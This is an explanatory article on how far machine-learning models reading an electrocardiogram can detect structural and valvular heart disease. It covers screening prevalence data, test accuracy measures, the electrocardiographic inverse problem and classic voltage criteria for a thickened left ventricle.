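# What AI can and cannot infer about heart structure and valves from an ECG, and what that means for opportunistic screening

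## What do an ECG and an echocardiogram each show, and what is opportunistic screening?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. An echocardiogram uses ultrasound to show the heart's chambers, walls, valves and blood flow. It is the test doctors use to diagnose structural heart disease, meaning abnormalities of the heart's muscle, chambers or valves. An ECG is simpler, and any trained nurse or technician can record one in a few minutes. In recent years, researchers have trained machine-learning models on pairs of the two tests from the same patients. Such a model, called an AI-ECG, takes only an ECG and outputs a score for a condition that doctors normally need an echocardiogram to find. The proposed use is to find people who have structural heart disease and do not know it.

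### The electrical recording

The heart has four chambers. Blood from the body enters the right atrium and passes to the right ventricle, which pumps it to the lungs. It returns to the left atrium and passes to the left ventricle, which pumps it through the aorta to the rest of the body. Four valves keep it moving forward: the tricuspid and mitral valves between the atria and the ventricles, and the pulmonary and aortic valves at the exits of the right and left ventricles.

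Each heartbeat begins in the sinoatrial node, a cluster of cells in the right atrium that discharge spontaneously. A wave of depolarisation, a brief reversal of the voltage across each cell's membrane, spreads through both atria and produces the P wave, the first small bump on the tracing. The first half of the bump comes from the right atrium and the second half from the left. After a short delay at the atrioventricular node, the wave enters the ventricles, which have much more muscle, and produces the tall, narrow QRS complex. The T wave follows as the ventricular cells return to their resting voltage. *Electrocardiography*, Cascino and Shea's chapter in the Merck Manual, gives the normal length of the QRS complex as 0.07 to 0.10 seconds.

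A standard ECG has twelve leads but only ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest. A lead is a voltage difference between two points, one of which may be an average of several electrodes. Six leads cover the vertical plane of the body, and the other six, V1 to V6, cover the horizontal plane. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the line goes up when depolarisation moves towards a lead's positive electrode and down when it moves away. One heartbeat therefore produces twelve different shapes, and a misplaced electrode changes some of them. The recording usually lasts ten seconds.

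Some structural changes alter the ECG in ways doctors have long recognized. A thickened ventricle can produce taller waves, and an enlarged left atrium can produce a broad, double-peaked P wave. But Cascino and Shea note that imaging has replaced the ECG as the main way to diagnose a thickened left ventricle. The ECG remains central to assessing rhythm disorders and suspected heart attacks.

### The ultrasound examination

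In the usual form of echocardiography, a sonographer holds a transducer against the chest. The transducer emits ultrasound and receives the echoes, which the machine turns into a moving picture. The sonographer can use the picture to measure the size of the chambers and the thickness of the walls, and to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Cascino and Shea, in *Echocardiography*, describe the other part of the examination, Doppler ultrasound, which measures the speed and direction of blood flow.

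Blood speeds up as it passes through a narrow opening, and a simplified form of Bernoulli's equation converts its velocity *v*, in metres per second, into a pressure difference across the opening of about 4*v*² millimetres of mercury (mmHg). If the jet through the aortic valve peaks at 4 m/s, the pressure in the left ventricle at that moment is about 64 mmHg higher than in the aorta. Velocity can also be used to estimate the area of the opening, because all the blood that leaves the ventricle has to pass through the valve. The faster the blood moves at the valve compared with the channel just below, the smaller the opening must be.

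Several conditions recur in AI-ECG research. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the aortic valve, which forces the left ventricle to work at higher pressure. Regurgitation is a leak through a valve. In mitral regurgitation, blood flows back from the left ventricle into the left atrium; in aortic regurgitation, from the aorta into the left ventricle; and in tricuspid regurgitation, from the right ventricle into the right atrium. A reduced ejection fraction means that the left ventricle pumps weakly; researchers have set the cutoff at various points between 35% and 50%. Left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening or increased mass of the left ventricle's wall, often after years of high blood pressure. Right ventricular dysfunction is weak pumping by the chamber that supplies the lungs. Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which sonographers estimate from the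 speed of a tricuspid leak. A clinical manual distributed by Skyscape gives the formula as 4*v*² plus the pressure in the right atrium, where *v* is the speed of the leak.

Cardiologists grade valve disease as mild, moderate or severe by cut-offs on these measurements. For aortic stenosis, *Unraveling the Enigma of Moderate Aortic Stenosis* (2024) gives the European definition of moderate disease: a peak velocity of 3 to 4 m/s, a mean pressure difference of 20 to 40 mmHg and a valve area of 1.0 to 1.5 cm². A higher velocity or pressure difference, or a smaller valve area, indicates severe stenosis. Mitral regurgitation is graded by how much blood leaks backwards. A Ugandan hospital study, *Prevalence and characteristics of primary left-sided valve disease in a cohort of 15,000 patients*, used the guideline values of 30 to 59 ml per beat for moderate disease and 60 ml or more for severe. Another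 criterion for severe disease is that at least half of the blood the ventricle ejects leaks backwards.

These cut-offs divide a continuum, so a patient with a jet velocity of 2.9 m/s differs very little from one with 3.0 m/s. According to *Moderate aortic stenosis identified during intensive care admission for a non-cardiac primary diagnosis* (2026), the velocity also rises when the heart pumps more blood than usual and falls when it pumps less, so a weak ventricle can make a narrowed valve look less severe than it is. The echocardiogram is the reference test here, but its measurements also have some error.

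### How much valve disease goes unnoticed

Valve disease can go undetected for years. Doctors usually refer patients for an echocardiogram because of symptoms or an abnormal sound heard through a stethoscope, but older people who move less may not notice that they have become breathless. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* (Theriault-Lauzier, Suc and colleagues, 2025) reports that general practitioners using a stethoscope detect significant valve disease in only 44% of the people who have it.

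The most cited measurement of undiagnosed valve disease is OxVALVE, a community study in Oxfordshire, England. *Large-scale community echocardiographic screening reveals a major burden of undiagnosed valvular heart disease* (d'Arcy, Coffey and colleagues, 2016) reports on its first 2,500 participants. The researchers wrote to people aged 65 and over at five general practices, leaving out those with a known valve diagnosis and those too ill or frail to attend. They scanned the volunteers at their local medical centre. The participants' mean age was 73, and 97.4% had minimal symptoms or none.

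The scans revealed new valve disease in 50.8% of participants: 44.4% had mild disease and 6.4% (159 people) had moderate or severe disease. The mild group included many people with aortic sclerosis, a thickening of the valve that does not obstruct blood flow. Moderate or severe disease was found in 3.3% of those aged 65 to 74 and 11.9% of those aged 75 or older. Leaking valves were more common than narrowed ones, with at least moderate tricuspid regurgitation in 2.7% of participants, mitral regurgitation in 2.3% and aortic regurgitation in 1.6%, compared with 0.7% for aortic stenosis.

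The "one in two" figure is repeated more often than the 6.4%. Theriault-Lauzier and colleagues, for instance, write that half of older adults have unrecognised valve disease, without adding that most of it is mild. This matters when planning a screening service, because mild disease seems to do little harm. In *Survival of people with valvular heart disease*, Taylor, Ordóñez-Mena and colleagues (2021) followed 3,511 OxVALVE participants for a median of six and a half years and found no clear link between mild disease and death after adjusting for age and other factors. They found no clear link for moderate or severe disease either, but only 182 participants had it, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial link.

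d'Arcy and colleagues also give a total of 11.3% for moderate or severe disease, diagnosed and undiagnosed together. That number is softer. It adds the 4.9% of patients who already had a valve diagnosis, on the assumption that all of them had at least moderate disease. The sample has limits as well: 99% of participants were White, the area is affluent, and only about half of those invited took part. If the volunteers were healthier than their neighbours, as volunteers often are, the true rate is higher.

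Other studies give different figures, mostly because they examined different people. *Prevalence of asymptomatic valvular heart disease in the elderly population* (Tsampasian, Militaru and colleagues, 2024) reports moderate or severe disease in 2.4% of 4,237 symptom-free British people aged 60 and over, with only seven severe cases. Its participants were younger than OxVALVE's, and it excluded anyone with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm associated in OxVALVE with more than three times the rate of significant valve disease. In the United States, researchers scanned 3,000 people aged 65 to 85 at home. The American College of Cardiology's *PREVUE-VALVE* (2025) puts the prevalence of moderate or worse disease at 8.2%, including cases already diagnosed. A fair estimate is that a few per cent of people over 65 have undiagnosed disease, rising to perhaps one in ten from the late seventies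 onwards.

### Why not scan everyone?

Cascino and Shea describe echocardiography as widely available and relatively inexpensive. That is true of one scan for a patient with a reason to have it, but screening takes many scans to find each case. At OxVALVE's rate, a service would perform about 16 scans for each new case of moderate or severe disease, and Tsampasian and colleagues needed 42, or 15 in people aged 75 and over. Each scan requires an experienced sonographer to perform it and a cardiologist to interpret it. In the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease*, Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), some of whom develop AI-ECG models, argue that this staffing limits access and can lengthen waits. They cite a Canadian study in which only 48.1% of patients in hospital with heart failure had access to an echocardiogram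 on site. In *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community using routine healthcare data*, Helbitz, Ginks and colleagues (2026) call widespread screening impractical because of cost and resources, and recommend finding a high-risk group first.

Opportunistic screening means looking for undiagnosed disease in people who are having a test or visit for another reason. For example, when a patient has an ECG before a knee operation, software can check the same recording for signs of valve disease. In an organised programme, by contrast, a health service invites everyone in a defined group, such as all residents of a certain age, and arranges the follow-up in advance. Testing people because they have symptoms is diagnosis, not screening, so a breathless patient with a murmur should have an echocardiogram regardless of an algorithm's result from the ECG.

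In practice, many of the people whom opportunistic software would check already have symptoms, because symptoms such as palpitations, dizziness and chest pain are the most common reason for recording an ECG. Heart disease is likely to be more common among them than among the OxVALVE volunteers. Some writers also extend the term to people who might otherwise have had no ECG. *Scalable screening for structural heart disease* (Antoniades and Chan, 2025), for example, applies it to single-lead devices in community settings.

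The argument for finding valve disease early is that it can then be treated early. The European Society of Cardiology's 2025 guidelines on valvular heart disease encourage early treatment for severe, high-gradient aortic stenosis, even in patients without symptoms. However, Antoniades and Chan caution that management remains poorly defined for symptom-free patients with moderate valve disease, who would make up most of the patients found by screening.

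### Measuring how well a test finds disease

Suppose 1,000 older people have an ECG, and 64 of them have undiagnosed moderate or severe valve disease, the rate found in OxVALVE. An imaginary AI-ECG flags 204 of the 1,000, and all 1,000 then have an echocardiogram.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 156 | 204 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 780 | 796 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

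Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 48 of 64, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag, 780 of 936, or 83%. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 48 of 204, or 24%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, 780 of 796, or 98%.

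The predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If 300 of the 1,000 people had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 66%. A PPV from a hospital's cardiology patients therefore does not automatically apply to patients in a general practice.

All four figures also depend on the threshold, the score at which the model flags a person. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. The AUROC, which some papers call the C-statistic, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

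Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of people a 20% probability of disease, about 20 in every 100 of them should turn out to have it. A good AUROC does not guarantee good calibration, because the AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people. Halving every predicted probability would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. Researchers often don't assess calibration. Helbitz and colleagues reviewed 33 tools for finding valve disease in routine health data, 15 of them based on the ECG, and found that only 11 of the 33 had been assessed for it.

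### From one condition to many

AI-ECG for structural disease began with detecting weak pumping. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in the United States published a neural network that estimated from a twelve-lead ECG whether the ejection fraction was 35% or lower. They had data on about 98,000 patients with both an ECG and an echocardiogram. These paired records made the work possible. Hospitals had stored ECGs and echocardiogram reports for years, so the echocardiogram could supply the right answer for each ECG and no one had to label the tracings by hand.

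The next models detected valve disease. In 2021 Cohen-Shelly and colleagues described a model for moderate to severe aortic stenosis, trained on about 259,000 ECGs, and a later model, ValveNet, added aortic and mitral regurgitation. In 2022 Ulloa-Cerna and colleagues described rECHOmmend, which used a composite label, a single yes-or-no target that is positive if any of several conditions is present. The label covered valve lesions, a reduced ejection fraction and a thickened wall between the ventricles. Pooling conditions makes positive cases more common, which raises the PPV, but a positive result doesn't show which condition the patient has. EchoNext, trained on more than 800,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, added right ventricular dysfunction, pulmonary hypertension and fluid around the heart.

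Commercial products followed in the same order. Abbaoui and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration issued the first clearance in October 2023, for a model that detects a low ejection fraction. They list three more products for the same condition by September 2025. In June 2026 the agency cleared a model that covers several structural conditions at once.

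## Why does the ECG carry only part of the information about heart structure and valves?

Heart valves are thin flaps of connective tissue that open and close in response to pressure changes on either side, and they produce no wave of their own on the ECG. A diseased valve affects the recording only indirectly, once the extra work it causes has changed the surrounding heart muscle. Theriault-Lauzier and colleagues list the usual effects on the ECG: signs of a thickened left ventricle or an enlarged left atrium, slowed conduction, and non-specific changes in the T wave and the ST segment just before it. Information about the valve is lost at each of the several steps between the disease and these signs.

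### From the valve to the skin

If a patient with aortic stenosis has a systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg and a pressure difference of 64 mmHg across the valve, the pressure in the left ventricle reaches roughly 180 mmHg. Someone with a healthy valve and an untreated blood pressure of 180 mmHg has about the same pressure in the ventricle. The muscle responds to the load whatever its cause, so the distinction between a narrow valve and high blood pressure is already partly lost in the muscle's response.

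The ventricle adapts to higher pressure by thickening. For a roughly spherical chamber, the stress in the wall is *Pr*/2*h*, where *P* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *h* the wall thickness. If the pressure rises by half, a wall that thickens from 10 to 15 mm brings the stress back to normal. A leaking valve gives the ventricle extra blood to pump, and the chamber mainly enlarges. These changes, called remodelling, usually take years, and their extent varies widely between people. Sager, Rusch and colleagues (2023), in *ECG left ventricular hypertrophy in aortic stenosis*, examined 279 Swiss patients with severe stenosis shortly before valve replacement. On the echocardiogram, only 47% had left ventricular hypertrophy, the structural change that doctors most expect to see on the ECG.

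Remodelling then alters the heart's electrical currents, which can raise or lower the voltage on the ECG. Extra muscle tends to make the QRS complex taller, while scar tissue (fibrosis) makes it smaller because it generates no current. Kampaktsis, Ullal and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of Electrocardiographic Left Ventricular Hypertrophy is Associated with Increased Mortality*, note that fibrosis and amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein, are more common in patients who need a valve replaced through a catheter, and that both are associated with lower voltage. The voltage can therefore rise as the ventricle thickens and fall again as the disease advances, so a mid-range value is compatible with early disease, late disease or no disease.

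Finally, the currents spread through the blood, lungs, muscle and fat to the ten electrodes on the skin. Any two of the six limb leads determine the other four by arithmetic, so a twelve-lead ECG contains only eight independent voltages at any instant.

### The forward problem

If we know the voltages on the surface of the heart, we can calculate the voltages on the skin. Researchers call this calculation the forward problem of electrocardiography. *Wavelet-promoted sparsity for non-invasive reconstruction of electrical activity of the heart* gives the standard equation:

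Φ_B = *A*Φ_H + *N*

Φ_H lists the voltages at many points on the heart's surface, Φ_B lists the voltages at the electrodes, and *N* is noise. Each entry in the matrix *A* weights the contribution of one point on the heart to one electrode. The weights depend on the positions of the heart and electrodes and on how well the tissues between them conduct electricity. The skin voltages follow the heart's voltages almost instantly, so the same matrix applies throughout the heartbeat, except for changes caused by the heart's movement.

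The forward problem, calculating the voltages on the skin from the heart's electrical activity, has one answer for each heart and torso. A doctor or computer reading an ECG faces the inverse problem of working back from the skin voltages to the heart.

### Why the calculation cannot simply run backwards

If a model describes the heart's surface by 500 points, a standard ECG provides eight equations for 500 unknowns. At least 492 independent patterns of heart voltage, *Z*, satisfy *AZ* = 0, so adding any of them to the true pattern leaves the ECG unchanged.

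More electrodes would reduce the number of invisible patterns but would not eliminate them. In 1853 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed that different arrangements of current sources inside a conductor can produce identical voltages on its surface. For example, a wavefront of uniform strength that spreads through the muscle as a complete sphere produces no voltage outside itself, however large it grows. It produces a voltage on the skin only once the sphere breaks open, such as when it reaches the edge of the muscle.

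Wavefronts can also cancel each other's effect on the ECG. For example, two equal patches of wavefront could be moving outwards on opposite walls of the left ventricle, 5 cm apart. One electrode lies on the right side of the body and one on the left, each 7.5 cm from the nearer patch and 12.5 cm from the farther one. In a uniform conductor, the voltage from a small patch falls with the square of the distance. If the nearer patch contributes +1.00 mV to an electrode, the farther patch contributes −0.36 mV, which is negative because that patch is moving away. Both electrodes are therefore at 0.64 mV, so the lead that measures the difference between them records zero.

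If both walls thicken and both wavefronts double in strength, the lead still records zero. If only the right-hand wall thickens and its wavefront becomes 25% stronger, the right electrode rises to 0.89 mV, the left falls to 0.55 mV, and the lead records 0.34 mV. If scarring instead makes the left-hand wavefront 25% weaker, the right electrode is at 0.73 mV and the left at 0.39 mV, so the lead again records 0.34 mV. This lead therefore cannot distinguish a thickened wall on one side from a scarred wall on the other. Another lead could separate these two cases, but in a real heart many wavefronts are active at once.

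Electrocardiographic imaging tries to solve the inverse problem with dozens or hundreds of electrodes and, usually, a CT scan that supplies the patient's own matrix. It typically aims to recover the voltages on the heart's outer surface, not the sources deep in the muscle. In theory, a perfect, noise-free map of the whole torso would determine those surface voltages. But *AI-Powered Noninvasive Electrocardiographic Imaging Using the Priori-to-Attention Network (P2AN)* explains that fine detail on the heart becomes very faint at the skin. If a pattern's voltage shrinks to a hundredth of its original value, recovering it means multiplying by 100, which also turns 0.01 mV of noise into a 1 mV error. *Physiology-based regularization of the electrocardiographic inverse problem* describes the same instability and concludes that a stable solution needs extra constraints.

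A common constraint, which *Impact of rigid cardiac motion on the accuracy of electrocardiographic imaging* uses, is to choose the heart voltages that minimise

‖*A*Φ_H − Φ_B‖² + λ²‖Φ_H‖²

The first term measures how badly the solution fits the recording. The second penalises large voltages, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty gives a single, stable answer by adding an assumption about what hearts are like, without any new measurement of the patient.

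An AI-ECG only has to estimate the probability of a condition, which is easier than mapping the heart. If two different hearts produce the same ECG, the ambiguity does no harm when both have aortic stenosis. But when only one does, no software can tell which one it is from the ECG alone. The best possible output is then the proportion of people with that ECG who have stenosis.

### Body size, lungs and electrode position

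Two people with identical hearts can have different ECGs because their bodies have different matrices. Fat and breast tissue move the electrodes farther from the heart. In the simple model above, increasing the distance from 7.5 to 9 cm lowers the voltage from a patch by about 30%. Over-inflated lungs also reduce the voltage because air-filled lung conducts poorly, and fluid around the heart reduces it by giving the current an easier path. To make its training data realistic, *Deep learning for atrial electrogram estimation* projected the same simulated heart signals through ten torso shapes, each with its own matrix.

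A patient's build affects the ECG. Sager and colleagues found that patients who met one of the ECG criteria for hypertrophy had a lower body mass index than those who did not, although the valve was about equally narrow in both groups.

Electrode position affects the ECG most on the chest, where the electrodes are close to the heart. If a nurse places V1 and V2 one rib space too high, the QRS complex in those leads changes shape and can suggest an old heart attack. An AI-ECG model that receives only the tracing has no direct measurement of the patient's chest or the electrode positions.

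### What each condition does to the ECG

The signs in this table are typical, but many patients have none of them. Bundle branch block in the table means a delay or interruption in one of the two pathways that carry the electrical signal into the ventricles. The strain pattern is a downward-sloping ST segment followed by an inverted T wave in the leads that face the left ventricle, mainly V5 and V6.

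| Condition | Load or damage | Typical ECG signs | Other causes of the same signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | High pressure in the left ventricle | Tall QRS complexes, strain, left bundle branch block | High blood pressure, inherited thickening of the heart muscle |
| Aortic regurgitation | Extra volume in the left ventricle | Tall QRS complexes, later strain | High blood pressure; athletic training (tall complexes) |
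| Mitral regurgitation | Extra volume in the left atrium and ventricle | Broad P wave, atrial fibrillation | High blood pressure, a stiff or weak left ventricle |
| Tricuspid regurgitation | Extra volume in the right atrium and ventricle | Tall P wave, atrial fibrillation, right bundle branch block | Lung disease, disease of the left heart |
| Reduced ejection fraction | Scarred or weakened muscle | Signs of an old heart attack, wide QRS complex, left bundle branch block | A small scar or a conduction fault in a heart that pumps normally |
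| Pulmonary hypertension | High pressure in the right ventricle | QRS complex directed to the right, tall upward wave in V1 | Right bundle branch block, lung disease |

In aortic stenosis, strain usually indicates advanced disease. Prihadi, Leung and colleagues (2018), in *Electrocardiographic Pattern of Left Ventricular Hypertrophy with Strain and Survival*, studied 1,437 Dutch patients with calcified aortic valves, from early thickening to severe stenosis. Those with strain had heavier left ventricles than those with no ECG signs of hypertrophy (138 against 114 g per square metre of body surface) and a lower ejection fraction (53% against 57%). They also cite an earlier trial in which 18.5% of patients with mild stenosis and 39.4% of those with severe stenosis had strain, so most patients with severe disease in that trial didn't have it.

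High blood pressure is the main condition that can look like aortic stenosis on an ECG. According to *Left ventricular hypertrophy* (2010), it is the most common cause of a chronically overworked, thickened ventricle. The review *Electrocardiographic left ventricular hypertrophy with strain pattern* reports strain in 2.1% to 36% of patients, with the highest rates from the years before good blood-pressure drugs. Because high blood pressure is so common, even a low rate of strain produces many misleading ECGs. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 older people have high blood pressure and that 10% of those, or 50 people, have strain. If aortic stenosis is as common in this group as undiagnosed aortic stenosis was in OxVALVE, seven of the 1,000 have it, and perhaps two or three of those seven have strain.

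In a French study of severe aortic stenosis, 65% of patients also had high blood pressure and 20% had coronary artery disease (Coisne, Ninni and colleagues, 2020, *Clinical significance of electrocardiographic markers of myocardial damage*). Greve, Dalsgaard and colleagues suggest in *Usefulness of the electrocardiogram in predicting cardiovascular mortality* that stenosis, high blood pressure and coronary disease may each change the ECG differently. Such differences would help a model tell the conditions apart, at least in patients who have only one.

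Leaking valves are harder to recognise. In mitral regurgitation the ventricle ejects part of its blood into the low-pressure atrium, so its wall thickens less than in aortic stenosis, and the clearest sign is often a change in the P wave. Theriault-Lauzier and colleagues describe a model for mitral regurgitation whose output depended mostly on the P and T waves, which fits this physiology. A leak that begins suddenly, such as when a cord supporting the valve snaps, can be severe before the heart has had time to remodel, so a critically ill patient's ECG may show little more than a fast heartbeat.

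Sometimes the heart muscle changes before a valve leaks. A stretched atrium or a dilated ventricle can pull apart the leaflets of a healthy mitral valve, which doctors call secondary regurgitation. An ECG may then reveal the cause before the leak begins. Theriault-Lauzier and colleagues cite a model trained to detect atrial fibrillation that also predicted which patients would later develop this kind of mitral regurgitation.

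Signs of right-heart disease tend to appear late on the ECG because the left ventricle has about three times as much muscle as the right and dominates the QRS complex. The right ventricle has to thicken considerably before its currents stand out. A reduced ejection fraction, by contrast, is a disorder of the muscle that generates the signal, so it affects the ECG more directly. This helps explain why AI-ECG models generally detect it better than they detect valve disease.

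### The voltage criteria for a thickened ventricle

Long before machine learning, cardiologists devised numerical rules for detecting left ventricular hypertrophy on an ECG. These rules use the sizes of the R wave, the upward peak of the QRS complex, and the S wave, the downward peak that follows it. On standard ECG paper, 1 mV is 10 mm high.

The Sokolow-Lyon criterion adds the depth of the S wave in V1 to the height of the R wave in V5 or V6. A total of 3.5 mV or more counts as hypertrophy. A patient with an S wave of 1.4 mV and an R wave of 2.3 mV has a total of 3.7 mV and meets the criterion.

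The Cornell voltage adds the height of the R wave in limb lead aVL to the depth of the S wave in V3. The usual cut-offs are 2.8 mV for men and 2.0 mV for women. The Cornell product multiplies this sum by the duration of the QRS complex, since the electrical signal takes longer to cross a thick wall. In the version Sager and colleagues used, a product of 2,440 mm·ms or more is positive. If the sum is 25 mm, a QRS duration of 100 milliseconds gives 2,500, which is positive, while 96 milliseconds gives 2,400, which is negative.

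*Accuracy of electrocardiography in diagnosis of left ventricular hypertrophy in arterial hypertension* (Pewsner, Jüni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 21 studies that compared ECG criteria for hypertrophy with echocardiography in 5,608 patients with high blood pressure. The Sokolow-Lyon criterion had a median sensitivity of 21% and a median specificity of 89%. The figures were 15% and 96% for the Cornell voltage, and 19.5% and 91% for the Cornell product. Results varied widely between studies, with Sokolow-Lyon sensitivities from 4% to 52%, and only three of the 21 studies met all the reviewers' quality standards. In a typical primary-care patient with high blood pressure, a negative ECG lowers the probability of hypertrophy only from 33% to 31%.

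Newer studies also report low sensitivity. *Seamens’ Sign*, a 2022 comparison, gives 5% for Sokolow-Lyon and 13% for Cornell. *Left ventricular hypertrophy among adults in a population-based cohort in Haiti* reports 8.2% for Sokolow-Lyon and 5.9% for Cornell voltage. Counting patients as positive if they met any of three criteria raised the sensitivity to 14%.

The criteria do better in severe aortic stenosis, but still not well. In the Swiss patients, Sokolow-Lyon had 40% sensitivity and 72% specificity for hypertrophy on the echocardiogram, while the Cornell product had 47% and 85%. The Cornell product's correlation with left ventricular mass was 0.42, so a linear relationship accounts for only about 18% of the variation in mass (0.42²).

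Voltage is also only one part of the tracing. The Romhilt-Estes score gives points for ST and T-wave changes, the shape of the P wave, and the direction and timing of the QRS complex, as well as for voltage. *How are ECG parameters related to cardiac magnetic resonance images?* reports that the Sokolow-Lyon criterion identified 32% of patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, while the Romhilt-Estes score identified 62%. In Sager and colleagues' patients, the score's sensitivity was only 17%, lower than the Sokolow-Lyon criterion's, so no single hand-made rule works best for every cause of hypertrophy.

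### How often is the ECG normal in severe aortic stenosis?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as normal. Two Japanese studies add to those already described. Taniguchi, Shiomi and colleagues (2016), in *Prognostic Significance of ST-Segment Elevation in Leads V1–2*, reviewed the ECGs of 211 patients with severe stenosis at a hospital in Kyoto. Mino, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Can left ventricular hypertrophy on electrocardiography detect severe aortic valve stenosis?*, studied 470 surgical patients, 126 of whom had severe stenosis. The table gives the share of patients with severe stenosis who had each sign.

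| Study | Patients with severe stenosis | Met the Sokolow-Lyon criterion | Had strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coisne and colleagues | 1,122 | 6% | 21% |
| Prihadi and colleagues | 398 | not reported | 31% |
| Sager and colleagues | 279 | 34% | not reported |
| Taniguchi and colleagues | 211 | 64% | 39% |
| Mino and colleagues | 126 | 60% | 33% |

Patient selection explains some of the range from 6% to 64% for the same voltage rule; the Japanese studies, for example, excluded people with bundle branch block. Body size may explain part of the rest, since the Japanese patients were slim (mean body mass index about 23 in the Kyoto study) and a thin chest wall raises the voltage. Because results vary this much, a cut-off that works in one hospital may not work in another.

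One third of Mino and colleagues' patients with severe stenosis had neither high voltage nor strain. About half of Coisne and colleagues' patients, judging from the numbers they report, had no strain, no bundle branch block and no hypertrophy by either the Sokolow-Lyon or the Romhilt-Estes rule. Yet BMJ Best Practice, a reference for clinicians, states that the ECG is abnormal in more than 90% of patients with aortic stenosis. These figures are compatible because atrial fibrillation, an old heart attack and minor T-wave changes also count as abnormal. Many older people without valve disease have them too.

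A completely normal ECG seems to be uncommon in severe stenosis, perhaps fewer than one case in ten, but a third to a half of patients appear to lack the recognised signs of an overloaded left ventricle. Most of the patients studied were already under hospital care, and 91% of those in the French study had symptoms. Screening would probably find people at an earlier stage, with fewer ECG signs.

### An upper limit from information theory

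Information theory gives the idea of a lossy chain an exact form. The mutual information between two quantities, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. Let *V* be the state of the valve, *R* the remodelling of the heart and *E* the ECG. If the valve affects the ECG only through remodelling, the three form a chain, *V* → *R* → *E*, and the data-processing inequality applies:

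*I*(*V*;*E*) ≤ *I*(*R*;*E*) and *I*(*V*;*E*) ≤ *I*(*V*;*R*)

The ECG cannot contain more information about the valve than it contains about the remodelling, or more than the remodelling contains about the valve. An AI-ECG score is calculated from the recording, so it cannot contain more information about the patient's valve than the recording does.

Suppose half the people in a group have valve disease, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each person. Remodelling is present in 80% of those with the disease and 20% of those without, and the ECG correctly shows whether it is present 80% of the time. Remodelling then carries 0.28 bits about valve disease, and the ECG carries 0.28 bits about remodelling. If the ECG reflects the disease only through remodelling, the errors at both steps combine, so the ECG is right about the valve 68% of the time and carries only 0.10 bits about it.

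Sager and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Patients who met the Peguero-Lo Presti criterion, a newer voltage rule, had larger hearts and higher pressures in the lungs than patients who didn't meet it, but their valves were about equally narrow. The ECG reflected the damage to the heart more than the size of the valve opening. But all the patients had severe stenosis, so there was little variation in valve narrowing for the ECG to detect. Across the full range of severity in Prihadi and colleagues' study, patients with ECG hypertrophy had faster jets through the valve, averaging about 3.3 m/s compared with 2.8 m/s in those without it.

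The inequality holds only if the valve and the ECG have no further connection once we know the remodelling. The direction of cause doesn't matter, so the inequality also covers secondary mitral regurgitation, where remodelling causes the leak. But the assumption fails when calcium from the aortic valve spreads into the conduction pathway beside it and causes a block without any change in the ventricle. It also fails because age and high blood pressure affect both the valve and the ECG, so a model can use their effects on the ECG to better guess the state of the valve. Treatment can provide similar clues, since digoxin, a drug for heart failure and atrial fibrillation, visibly alters the ST segment.

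The argument also requires *R* to be the complete state of the heart, including scar tissue and changes inside the cells. An echocardiogram measures only part of that state, so an AI-ECG could detect aortic stenosis better than it detects a thickened wall without breaking the rule.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The sections on voltage criteria and strain cover only signs that people noticed and wrote down. These signs have low sensitivity, but the ECG may still contain information they don't capture. The Sokolow-Lyon criterion, for example, uses two measurements, while a ten-second recording of eight independent leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 40,000.

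Good evidence supports this counter-argument. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reviews models that detect a low ejection fraction or a high blood potassium level from ECGs on which doctors may see nothing specific. It also reports that, among people with a normal ejection fraction, those flagged by a model were more likely to develop a weak ventricle later. This suggests that the models sometimes detect disease before it crosses the diagnostic threshold on an echocardiogram. The ECG can also hold information that the echocardiogram lacks. *Electrocardiographic Versus Echocardiographic Left Ventricular Hypertrophy in Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Budkiewicz, Surdacki and colleagues, 2021) notes that high voltage predicts a worse outcome in aortic stenosis even after accounting for hypertrophy on the echocardiogram.

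But a model that outperforms doctors has not necessarily found the electrical effect of the disease. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) warns that it may instead use shortcuts, such as traces of a patient's age, other illnesses or the recording device. The same doubt applies when people flagged by a model later develop heart disease, since older and sicker people are more likely both to be flagged and to develop it. In Mino and colleagues' patients, age alone separated those with severe stenosis from the rest as well as the Sokolow-Lyon voltage did, with an AUROC of 0.675 for each.

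So the ECG contains more than doctors can read from it and less than an echocardiogram shows about the valves. Nobody knows exactly where the limit lies. In principle, the best possible test ranks patients by the ratio

*p*(*E* | disease) / *p*(*E* | no disease)

which compares how likely a given ECG is in people with and without the disease. No other way of ranking them from the ECG can achieve a higher AUROC. Calculating the ratio would require the full distribution of ECGs in both groups, and with 40,000 numbers per recording, no dataset is large enough to supply it. A trained model approximates the ratio. Its true accuracy in a population is therefore a minimum for what is possible there, not a maximum.

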